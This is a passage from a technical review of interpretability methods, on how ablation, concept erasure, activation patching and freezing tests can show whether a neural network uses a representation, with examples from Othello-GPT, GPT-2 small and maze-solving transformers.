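Other ways of choosing the ten heads worked about as well. Averaged over model families, removing the ten heads together did 6.70 times as much damage as removing random heads when Gong and colleagues chose them by growth, and 6.86 times as much when they used a gradient-based method on the intact model. One Qwen model, with a ratio of about 22 for both methods, raises both averages considerably. A method can also score well on this test by finding heads that were already important, whether or not they are backups, so the test provides little evidence that hidden backups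 are common in these models.

### Erasing a property at every layer

The units in a joint removal don't have to be components. They can also be copies of the same information at different layers. *LEACE* introduces a procedure called concept scrubbing, which erases a property throughout a network:

1. Fit an eraser to the activations that enter the first layer, and apply it.
2. Run the first layer on the erased activations.
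3. Fit a new eraser to what enters the second layer, and apply it.
4. Continue in this way through the last layer.

The order matters because each erasure changes the activations in later layers. Erasers fitted separately to the intact network might miss some of the property when used together. The procedure is also a natural way to counter recomputation. If a layer derives the property again, the next eraser deletes its linear trace before the following layer reads it.

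*LEACE* used concept scrubbing to erase part-of-speech information from seven language models. The table shows how well the models then predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The last column shows the result for a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

| Model | Intact | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
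| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions had little effect, and *LEACE* concludes that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. However, three of the Pythia models did worse than the predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model could match that predictor without any information about parts of speech, so the altered activations probably also disrupted later layers. The size of the loss is therefore a poor measure of how much the models use parts of speech.

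The experiment also doesn't show how much of the loss comes from erasing the property at many layers at once. To calculate the interaction between layers, one would have to erase parts of speech from each layer of the same models separately. The single-layer results in *LEACE* can't be used for this because they come from a different model, BERT.

### A joint test for a board record

Nobody appears to have published either joint test for a board state, whether by erasing a disc's colour at every layer of Othello-GPT or by erasing it at one layer and then searching for the components that take over. Recent work still relies largely on decoding. For example, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) uses probes at layer 5 to distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones, but leaves causal tests to future work.

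The main ingredients are available. Nanda and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer, so there is a known direction for each disc's colour at each layer. An experiment on the disc on E6 could go as follows:

1. Select positions in which the legality of some move depends on the colour of E6.
2. Erase that colour at one layer, at every token position, while keeping the information that the square is occupied. Measure how far the logits of the dependent moves shift.
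3. Repeat this for each of the other layers.
4. Erase the colour at several layers together, fitting the erasers in order.
5. Subtract the sum of the single-layer effects from the joint effect.

If later layers rebuild the colour, the joint effect should be much larger than the sum of the individual effects. If the network doesn't use the colour at any layer, all the effects should be close to zero. Because Othello-GPT has only eight layers, an experimenter could test all 255 combinations of layers instead of guessing which ones matter.

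Because erasing only deletes information, it also avoids the problem of what an edit should write at earlier token positions.

If the erasers acted only at the start of each layer, attention heads could recompute the colour from the list of moves, and the MLP in the same layer could use it before the next eraser. The experimenter would therefore need another eraser before each MLP. Even then, information in a nonlinear form could get through.

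Conditional co-ablation could then help find what rebuilds the colour. The main set would be the colour of E6 at layer 5, and the candidates would be the 24 attention heads and three MLPs in the last three layers. The decomposition into interactions still holds because it only requires making each removal both separately and in combination. Candidates whose removal has a much larger effect once the colour is missing would be the most likely sources of the rebuilt record. Many of these components probably serve other squares too, so one would need to compare their effects on moves that depend on E6 with their effects on moves that don't.

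### Problems with removing many things

Conditional co-ablation depends on knowing the main set, though it works fairly well when that set is incomplete. When Gong and colleagues removed only one of the three name movers, they still found the backups, with a result of 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct three did more harm, lowering the result to 0.74. For a world representation, the main set would usually come from a probe, which may have found a copy that the network doesn't use.

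Searching without a main set quickly becomes impossible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of all sizes. Even the completeness test for a circuit of 26 heads would involve about 67 million subsets.

A search that adds one component at a time to the set being removed takes much less compute, but it can miss hidden backups. If a network holds three copies of a fact, removing the first two has no effect, so after finding the first copy the search has no evidence for choosing the second.

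Removing many parts at once can also damage functions unrelated to the property. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the name task after losing any single MLP layer other than the first, but not after losing all eleven later ones. The later MLPs may compensate for each other, or removing so many may break the model as a whole.

Removing more heads does not always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with their outputs on sentences with other names, and the score fell by 3.68. When they replaced only the 26 heads of the circuit, it fell by about 4.7. Some of the other 118 heads must therefore have been pushing the model towards the wrong name once the circuit was gone. An experimenter who removed all the heads would have underestimated the circuit's importance, because that would also have removed this opposing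 influence.

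## Can use be shown by putting information in, or by holding later components fixed?

Joint removal exposes a backup only if the experimenter removes the right combination of components. Two other tests depend less on guessing that combination. In a restoration test, the experimenter starts with a run that lacks the information and puts it back in one place. In a freezing test, the experimenter removes the information from an intact run but holds later components at their normal outputs so they can't compensate.

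### Putting information back

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe how to copy activations from one run of a model into another. A language model should complete "The Louvre is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which activations carry the difference, one can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
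2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat this for every component of interest.

Copying saved activations into another run is a restoration test if they come from a run that shows the behaviour and go into one that doesn't. Copying in the opposite direction is a removal test, because it is a form of resample ablation. Neither test's result implies the other's. Heimersheim and Nanda say that restoration shows which activations are sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while removal shows which are necessary to maintain it.

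Restoration works well on the toy network with the spare unit. It starts with an input where s = 0, for which the output is normally 0, and sets one unit to the value it has when s = 1.

| Unit restored | Copy version | Backup version | Recomputation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | y = 1 | y = 1 | y = 1 |
| b | y = 1 | y = 0 | y = 1 |
| u | y = 0 | y = 0 | y = 0 |

Restoring a unit's activation turns the output on for exactly those units that contribute to it in the intact network, although removing any one of them changes nothing. The test misses the backup version of b because that version is inactive in the run that supplies the activations, which leaves nothing to restore. Only forcing b on, as Mueller recommends, would reveal it.

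The method requires a run that lacks the information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested restoration in models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that different ways of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions. One common way is to add random noise, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that if the noise is slightly too weak, the model can still produce the right answer without restoration.

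### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Whether a component can be found by removing it or by restoring it depends on how later components combine its output with others. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a one-layer network in which two attention heads feed a function m. In an AND or OR gate, each head contributes 1 to the input x, while in an ADDER gate the heads contribute 1 and 1.5.

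AND: m(x) = max(0, x − 1)

OR: m(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

ADDER: m(x) = max(0, x)

The table shows the output with both heads on, with one head removed, and with one head restored after both have been off.

| Gate | Both on | Both off | Effect of removing one | Effect of restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Removal misses the heads in the OR gate because either is enough. Restoration misses the heads in the AND gate because each needs the other. The two effects differ by the interaction term defined in the previous section. With a and b both missing, the loss is E(a, b), and restoring a reduces it to E(b), so

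effect of restoring a = E(a, b) − E(b) = E(a) + I(a, b)

Whether an Othello move is legal depends on both an OR gate and an AND gate. The move needs only one line of trapped discs (OR), but every disc on that line must have the right colour (AND). Removing one disc's colour from the network's representation may therefore change nothing, because another line keeps the move legal. Restoring that colour may also have no effect, because the network still lacks the other colours on the line.

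An unsuccessful restoration is therefore as ambiguous as an unsuccessful removal. Restoring an activation that holds one of the two inputs an AND gate needs can leave the output unchanged because the other input is still missing. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains these techniques to non-experts, doesn't account for this case when it concludes from an unchanged output that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

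A successful restoration also doesn't show where the network computed the information. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by promoting "Prize". Removal identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but restoration identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's saved output already includes the effects of the earlier components. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes a similar point, that restoration identifies where information takes effect, which may be a component that only routes or gathers it.

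For a board record, one could start with the joint erasure proposed in the previous section, which deletes the colour of E6 at every layer. One could then restore the intact value at the input to a single layer and erase it again right after that layer. If the logits of the dependent moves recover, that layer must be able to read the colour and turn it into something the remaining layers can use. If they don't, two layers might each need the colour.

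### Sorting connections in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues used the contrast between removal and restoration to classify the connections between components in GPT-2 small. Their tasks were the one with Mary and John, choosing a plausible final year for a war that began in a given year, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject. They ran three existing search methods in both directions and sorted the results:

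- Connections found only by removal belong to AND gates.
- Connections found only by restoration belong to OR gates.
- Connections found by both belong to ADDER gates.

Cutting the combined set reduced the model's performance more than cutting a set of equal size found by removal alone. One would expect this if removal had missed interchangeable connections.

They also repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs of results. A search that uses only removal tends to keep one connection from an OR gate and discard the others, and which one it keeps can depend on chance. For the task with Mary and John, the table shows how many more connections differed with removal alone than with both methods.

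| Search method | 1,000 connections | 5,000 connections |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 21.8 | 127 |
| Gradient-based estimate | 4.7 | 14.5 |
| Learned mask | 89.6 | 509.5 |

The gradient-based estimate varies least because, with removal alone, it detects none of the connections in an OR gate and so involves no arbitrary choice.

The AND and OR labels are less secure. Effects in a trained network come in degrees, so a connection that falls just above the cut-off in one search and just below it in the other would count as part of an AND or OR gate. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by making both searches return the same number of connections, but this assumes that the searches should be aligned that way. Their check that removing a single OR connection has little effect is also partly circular, because they labelled the connection OR after the removal search failed to find it.

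The proportions also depend on the search method. The greedy method found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while the other two found far fewer OR connections, so we can't tell from this study how common redundancy is. In all three tasks, ADDER gates contributed most to the output, which fits Mueller's expectation that several causes of the same effect usually add up. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from components with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head.

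### Holding later components fixed

If an experimenter removes a representation and holds every later component fixed, the remaining loss is the direct effect. As in the toy network, this can show that the network uses a representation that has a backup, but not one that has a second copy. It also fails when the network recomputes the representation on every input, because holding later components fixed preserves a spare that is already active.

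A study that freezes later components but not normalisation can still underestimate the effect of a removal. When Rushing and Nanda held every later attention and MLP output fixed but recalculated the normalisation factor, part of the lost logit came back.

Freezing all later components also creates a false negative for a world state in the middle layers. Suppose a record c of a disc's colour affects a move's logit only through a later MLP, which reads c and adds 4. If c is missing, a backup adds 4 instead.

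| Condition | MLP adds | Backup adds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| c removed, nothing frozen | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| c removed, both frozen | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| c removed, only the backup frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If nothing is frozen, the backup compensates for the removal of the record. If both the backup and the MLP are frozen, the MLP still adds 4, as it did when it could read c. The removal shows that the network was using the record only if the backup is frozen and the MLP is left free to change.

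The same limitation may have affected earlier findings about compensation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers because they measured direct contributions to the logits, a method that becomes less reliable further from the output. Their own dose experiments measured total effects instead.

### Following one path at a time

Selective freezing seems to require knowing where the backup is. Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda also describe, avoids this by removing information from the input to only one chosen component. In the example above, the experimenter would give the MLP an input without c and leave c in place for everything else. The MLP would then add 0, and so would the backup, because it still receives c. The logit would fall to 0, and the experimenter would not need to identify the backup.

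Path patching can also help to recognise a counterweight. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two arrangements of components A and B. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or cancels that effect. Ordinary patching of A and B can't distinguish the two arrangements, but patching only the direct path from A to the output changes the result only in the second.

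For Othello-GPT, an experimenter could erase the colour of E6 from the input to one attention head or MLP at a time. No layer could then rebuild the colour before it reaches that component. Later components might still compensate for what this one fails to write, so the experimenter should measure the change in this component's output as well as in the logits. The bracket study by Sharma and colleagues shows why the place of intervention could matter, since the encoded depth looked unused until they intervened on queries and keys.

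A change in one component's output doesn't prove that the rest of the network uses that output, so one would have to follow the path further. Frozen runs are also artificial, because they combine a stream that lacks the colour with outputs that the network computed from the colour, and later layers may never have received that combination in training.

### Adding and removing connections in a maze

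Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, compared adding a fact about the world with removing one. They trained six-layer transformers to read a semicolon-separated list of connections between neighbouring maze cells, followed by a start and a target, and to write out the shortest path. They studied two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes.

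In both networks, attention heads in the first layer collect information about the two cells of a connection at the semicolon after it. To see how the networks encode this information, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after that layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few features out of a large set. Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan combined a feature for the specific connection with a general one that appeared for every connection.

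Spies and colleagues think this combination explains why earlier attempts to edit maze networks like Stan with linear probes failed. Moving the activations along a single probe direction would also have disturbed the general feature. If so, those failures were false negatives, since the network did use its record of the maze but the edits were too imprecise to show it.

For each connection, they took 200 examples and switched its feature on or off (by setting it to zero), then checked whether the network's path suited the altered maze. Switching a feature on changed the path as intended more often than switching it off.

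Only Terry allows a fair test of this asymmetry, because all of Stan's removals failed for an unrelated reason. The mazes for the removal test contained an extra connection for the experimenters to delete, which made the list longer than Stan could handle.

Spies and colleagues suggest that the network may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Recomputation could produce the same pattern. Setting a feature to zero after the first layer leaves the connection's two cells in the list, where heads in later layers could read them again. Rereading the list would not cancel an added connection in the same way, because the list has no entries for missing connections.

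Adding a connection was also a larger intervention than removing one. A connection that isn't in the maze has no semicolon of its own, so the experimenters switched its feature on at every semicolon, at the highest value observed in a small set of examples. Switching a feature off had an effect at little more than one semicolon, because the feature was almost always zero at the others. A fairer comparison would add a connection at only one position and, when removing a connection, would also hide the original cells from later layers.

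Adding Stan's features at unrelated semicolons worked in 35% of cases, although Stan failed when the same extra connection appeared in the text. Its later layers can evidently use a connection that its ordinary input could not have supplied. This shows that the rest of the network can respond to the feature, but not how the network solves mazes of that size, because it doesn't solve them without the intervention.

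### An insertion through a dormant pathway

Putting information in can also produce the opposite error, in which an intervention succeeds through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units,

h₁ = x  h₂ = 0  h₃ = x

and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ could affect the output but is 0 on every input.

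Suppose an experimenter copies information from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along one direction v of length 1. The patched activation is

h + (p′ − p) · v

where p and p′ are the positions of the current and the saved activations along v. For v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the difference p′ − p is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes

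0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The output is exactly right for x = 5, even though h₃ still holds 1. The direction v combines a unit that varies with x but doesn't affect the output with a constant unit that does affect it, so the correct output is misleading evidence that v is where the network stores x.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. On the task with Mary and John, they used optimisation to search for a direction along which patching would reverse the model's preference between the two names. They found one inside an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task, and the direction seemed to encode the order of the names. They expect such directions to be common, because an MLP's hidden activations can vary in many ways that don't affect the layer's output.

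They also report a success in the residual stream, where the same procedure found a direction for the order of the names that further experiments confirmed. They consider patches there less prone to the problem.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that such interventions reveal facts about how a network represents information, and that the proposed test for an illusion can rule out good explanations.

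The test removes the part of v that the output matrix maps to zero, then repeats the patch with what remains. If the effect nearly disappears, the original result counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues apply the test to h₃ in the copying network, which both sides accept as the right answer. Removing that part from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full change.

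This counterexample depends on how the remainder is scaled. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, but the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but repeating the patch with the rescaled remainder gives an output of 5. The rescaled remainder of the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5. Because the copying network has only one output, every rescaled remainder points the same way, so the test can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one.

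Their more general argument doesn't depend on this calculation. On ordinary inputs, activations vary in some directions that later layers use and in others that they don't. A direction that tracks a real feature will often have components of both kinds, so an unused component doesn't by itself discredit the direction.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 small is weak. Patches along the directions in MLP layers produced the intended answer in only 0.0% to 4.2% of cases, although the model solves 91.6% of the original problems. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied on changes in logits, which can be large without reversing the answer. The low accuracy shows that these directions control the model poorly, but it doesn't explain why a layer that hardly matters to the task can shift the logits at all.

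The two sides may not disagree very much. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The choice of word also matters less than which kind of use one wants to establish. In the copying network, h₂ can control the output, but it carries nothing on any ordinary input. A successful insertion shows that the network can use information in a certain place, which is weaker than showing that it does.

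The edits to Othello-GPT also insert information, but they are less exposed to this problem. The researchers chose directions for how well they tracked the board in ordinary games, not for their effect on the output, and made the edits in the residual stream. A very strong edit could still push the activations into a range where a normally inactive component responds.

Combining insertion with freezing would be a more direct check. In the copying network, holding h₂ at 0 while patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the output at 1, whereas patching h₃ still changes it to 5. In a trained network, one could freeze the directions that barely vary on ordinary inputs and see whether the insertion still works. The experimenter would have to use varied inputs to avoid freezing a direction that is inactive only on certain prompts.

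## When does an unchanged output justify calling a representation unused?

An unchanged output is evidence that a representation is unused only if the same tests would change the output when applied to a representation the network does use. An experimenter can check this by running the tests on networks where it is already known which representations are used.

### Networks that encode what their task never needs

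Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created such cases by selecting the training data. Their task was to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense can't help a network classify these pairs, because it never varies. They built similar sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

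They then probed the trained networks with sentences in which the property did vary. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of unselected pairs. The table gives the range of probe accuracy across four types of network. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Property | Constant in training | Free to vary in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 78.4–82.8% | 80.4–82.9% |
| Number of the subject | 75.7–79.5% | 76.6–81.5% |
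| Number of the object | 72.4–75.5% | 72.7–76.1% |

The networks encoded each property about equally well whether or not it could have helped them. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, probes still scored 61% to 71% on networks trained on data where the property was constant.

The selection was imperfect because the researchers labelled the sentences with a parser that matched the reference labels only 88% to 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks.

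Ravichander and colleagues did not remove these properties from the trained networks. Removing them should leave the answers unchanged, but a careless removal might not. Suppose every input sentence is in the past tense, so a unit that marks past tense is always 1. The unit adds 2 to a score, and the network has learned a constant of −2 that cancels it. Setting the unit to 0 lowers the score by 2, even though the unit carries no information on these inputs. Replacing it with its average value, 1, leaves the score unchanged.

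### Planted circuits and known redundancy

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers, each trained to follow a known circuit and leave its other components unused. During training, they replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with activations from other inputs, and penalised the network if its output changed. They trained the main models until these replacements never changed the answer on validation data. Without this penalty, some components outside the circuit considerably affected the output.

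The guarantee covers only inputs from the network's own task. The training also discourages the redundancy that makes removal tests unreliable. When the researchers replaced activations inside the circuit, they required the output to follow the new values, but a network with a second copy elsewhere would tend to keep its old answer. These networks can therefore be used to measure how often a test mistakes an unused component for a used one, but they are of little use for measuring how often it mistakes a used component for an unused one. One could plant a backup by training a network to keep its answer when only one of two copies changes and to alter it when both do.

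*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a broader benchmark that tests methods for locating important components or variables across four tasks and five models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes a concern that results from synthetic networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

GPT-2 small has naturally occurring redundancy that can be used to check a freezing test. Gong and colleagues removed its three name movers, which lowered the score only slightly, then held the eight documented backup heads at their normal outputs, and the score fell by a further 0.57. A freezing test that detects no backup here is too weak to rule out a backup for a board record. Even in this well-studied case the margin is modest, since freezing eight random heads lowered the score by 0.27 on average, with a spread of 0.37.

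### What each explanation predicts

The next table lists the results that five tests should give under each explanation when removing a record of one fact has caused little or no change. "Spare" means whatever made up for the loss, including a counterweight. In the "unused" row, it means the encoding that the network relies on, if there is one. Joint removal counts as "worse" if it does more damage than either removal alone. Restoration puts only this record back into a run that otherwise lacks the fact.

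| Explanation | Single removal | New probe on later layers | Joint removal with the spare | Removal with the spare frozen | Restoration | Same predictions as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | No change | Fact present or absent | Not worse | No change | No recovery | – |
| Another copy in the layer | Little or no change | Present | Worse | Little or no change | Recovery | Copies elsewhere, recomputed |
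| Copies at other layers or positions | Little or no change | Present | Worse | Little or no change | Recovery | Another copy, recomputed |
| Recomputed | Little or no change | Present | Worse | Little or no change | Recovery | Another copy, copies elsewhere |
| Backup component | Little or no change | Present or absent | Worse | Output changes | Recovery | – |
| Counterweight | Little or no change | Absent | Not worse | Output changes | Little or no recovery | – |

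Each row assumes that only one explanation applies. Three rows are identical, but an experimenter who only wants to know whether the network uses the record doesn't need to tell them apart. An experimenter who does want to tell them apart could erase the fact from the whole layer, first at one position and then at all positions. If the fact returns only after the first erasure, another position held a copy. If it returns after both, a later layer recomputed it.

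When a second component cancels a representation's effect almost exactly, the representation looks unused in every test except freezing. Removing both together is then the only way to tell whether the second component cancels the representation's effect or serves as its backup.

The new probe can't settle the question by itself, because it could give either result when the record is unused. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) reports a related check on a model trained to keep certain features in 16 of its 3,072 dimensions. Probes on the other 3,056 dimensions were less accurate than probes on the original model, but some information remained. This check shows how much of a copy is left, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that copy.

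The results in the joint and frozen columns depend on choosing the right spare. With the wrong one, every row can look like disuse. The results also depend on how much is removed at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a network in which removing one unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to training that spreads each feature over many units, and recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once.

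### A hypothetical test of one disc

The following case applies these tests to Othello-GPT and the colour of the disc on E6, but all the numbers are invented.

1. Choose the positions. The experimenter takes 2,000 positions, each from a different game, in which one move is legal only because E6 has its present colour. The measure is that move's logit minus the highest logit of an illegal move, and averages 6.0.
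2. Check that the measure can detect use. Changing the colour of E6 at every layer lowers the margin by 7.5.
3. Erase the colour after layer 5, at every token position. The margin falls by 0.1, the same as after erasing two random directions.
4. Train new probes. Immediately after the erasure, they can't distinguish "mine" from "yours". After layer 7, they succeed on 95% of positions, so later layers have supplied the colour again.
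5. Delete the colour from everything that layers 6 and 7 write, first with the record from layer 5 in place and then without it.

The eraser must be trained on ordinary positions, because in the selected ones the colour of E6 is correlated with whether the move is legal. An eraser trained on those could remove information about legality along with the colour.

Step 5 could turn out in two ways.

| What the experimenter deletes | Fall in the margin, case A | Fall in the margin, case B |
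|---|---|---|
| The record after layer 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| What layers 6 and 7 write about the colour | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Both | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In case A, either source is nearly enough on its own. Restoring the record after deleting both would recover 4.5 − 0.4 = 4.1 logits, so the network can use the record. In case B, restoring the record would recover nothing, because the network depends on what the later layers write.

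Case B could still involve a counterweight. Path patching would show whether any later component responds to the record in a way that affects the margin. If none does, the record from layer 5 appears to be unused in these positions.

This verdict would apply to one record, not to the colour itself. The network uses the colour of E6 in both cases, since deleting both sources causes a 4.5-logit drop. Step 3 alone would not have shown this or the difference between the two cases.

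### Controls for a result near zero

An experimenter should first choose the inputs carefully, because averaging over positions that don't depend on the representation can hide the effect of removing it. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel, so the experimenter should report the typical size of the change, regardless of direction, as well as its average.

The output measure must be finer than the top choice. Suppose two components each contribute 3 to a score, and the decision depends on the sign of their sum. Removing either component lowers the score from 6 to 3 but leaves the decision unchanged. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves that, even without self-repair, a network can keep its decision after any single component is removed, although copying any one of those components from another input reverses it.

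| Intervention on one component | Score before | Score after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it on A | 6 | 3 | unchanged |
| Remove it on B | −2 | −1 | unchanged |
| Copy its value from A into B | −2 | 2 | reversed |

Copying the value changes the score by the difference between the component's two values, 3 − (−1) = 4. Removing the component on B changes the score by only 1, too little to change the decision.

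A measured effect of exactly zero can also come from the measuring procedure. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a check in which an intervention pushed a small model's output into a range that the model's last step clips to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0 when it should have been positive.

The removal itself also needs checking, because an output can stay the same when the removal barely changes the activations. Jiang found that a probe can pick out a direction along which activations barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba network that tracked parity, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and removing it lowered accuracy by 0.02%. Removing all the directions found by repeated probing destroyed almost all of the network's performance. Jiang therefore disregards single-direction results unless activations vary at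 least three times as much along that direction as along a random one.

Jiang also warns that the probe and the removal may act on different vectors. A Mamba block returns its own output separately from the residual stream it received. Code that saves only the incoming stream misses the block's contribution, and near either end of the network the saved vector had a relative error of over 90%. An experimenter could then find a direction in one vector and remove it from another.

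Random directions used as controls should match the removed ones in number and, as far as possible, in how much the activations vary along them. A direction that has failed an earlier test is also a useful control. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablates such a direction at every layer, on the reasoning that any change in behaviour would indicate that ablation disrupts the model generally.

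Those comparisons guard against false positives. A comparison with a representation known to be used guards against false negatives, but only if the effect of removing that representation is about as weak as the one the experimenter wants to rule out. The 7.5-logit effect in step 2 shows that the measure works, but it doesn't show that the measure could detect an effect of 0.3 logits.

A negative result can come from an insensitive test. Truong (2026) checked for this in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, a study of training checkpoints, by adding artificial signals of known strength. The test detected these signals only when they were substantially stronger than the corresponding component in the real data. Truong considers insensitivity unlikely, but this result seems to suggest otherwise, since the test could have missed a real signal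 of the measured size.

Finally, the result should be an interval, because "not significant" can describe either a tiny effect or a noisy experiment. Suppose two experiments differ only in the number of positions, and the average loss is 0.1 logits in both.

| Positions | 95% interval for the loss | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.5 to 1.7 | Only losses above 1.7 |
| 2,000 | −0.06 to 0.26 | Losses above 0.26 |

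Neither result is significant, but only the larger experiment supports a claim that the record matters little. The experimenter should decide beforehand how large a loss would count as use. If several positions come from the same game, the experimenter should calculate the interval by resampling whole games, because positions within a game are not independent. *A Capitulation Direction* similarly resamples questions rather than the five episodes recorded for each.

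### When the removal itself does the damage

Small removals can miss a backup copy of the representation, but large ones are more likely to disrupt later layers by giving them activations they never normally receive. In case B, for example, if the joint removal caused an extra logit of general damage, the unused record would look useful.

Projecting k random directions out of a d-dimensional vector removes, on average, a fraction k/d of its squared length.

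| Removal | k | d | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square in Othello-GPT | 2 | 512 | 0.4% |
| All 64 squares in Othello-GPT | 128 | 512 | 25% |
| The point where random removal began to do damage in Jiang's bracket task | 32 | 128 | 25% |

Erasing one square should therefore be fairly safe, at least at a single layer. Erasing the whole board would remove the same share of directions as the random removals that began to harm Jiang's much smaller networks. It could disturb the network more than those removals did, because board directions probably carry more of the activation than random ones. Repeating any erasure at many layers adds to the disturbance.

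A larger effect is not necessarily better evidence. When Canby and colleagues increased the strength of gradient-based edits to BERT, task accuracy fell the most at strengths beyond the one where the edits were most reliable. At those higher strengths, the edits changed the target property almost completely, but they also disturbed the other property much more.

One way to detect general damage is to measure behaviour that shouldn't depend on what was removed. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and eight other heads, then measured how far the model's predictions on unrelated text diverged from normal.

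| Additional heads removed | Divergence on unrelated text |
|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.09 |
| Heads chosen by growth in their effect | 0.14 |
| Random heads | 0.24 |
| Heads chosen by their effect after the first removal | 0.47 |

Removing the last group did about five times as much unrelated damage as removing the documented backups, so some of its effect on the name task could reflect general harm to the model.

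The corresponding check for E6 uses moves whose legality doesn't depend on that square. If joint erasure lowers the margin by 4.5 logits for moves that depend on E6 and by 0.3 for the others, most of the loss is specific to E6. If both margins fall by 4.5, the experiment provides little evidence about the disc's representation. Nearby moves make the best comparison because their representations are more likely to overlap with the removed directions.

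### Can one always suppose another backup?

A critic could accept all these results and still suggest that an untested backup hid the effect. Any finite set of experiments leaves some combination untried, so on this view nobody can ever establish that a representation is unused.

Experimenters usually respond by limiting the claim to the inputs, candidates and joint removals they tested. In Othello-GPT, for example, the 64 attention heads and 8 MLPs form about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible sets, of which only 62,268 contain one, two or three components. If any one of m spare components can replace the representation, the output changes only when all m are removed with it. If the output stayed the same when the representation was removed with each of the 62,268 sets, that would rule out up to three such spares among these components, but not four or more.

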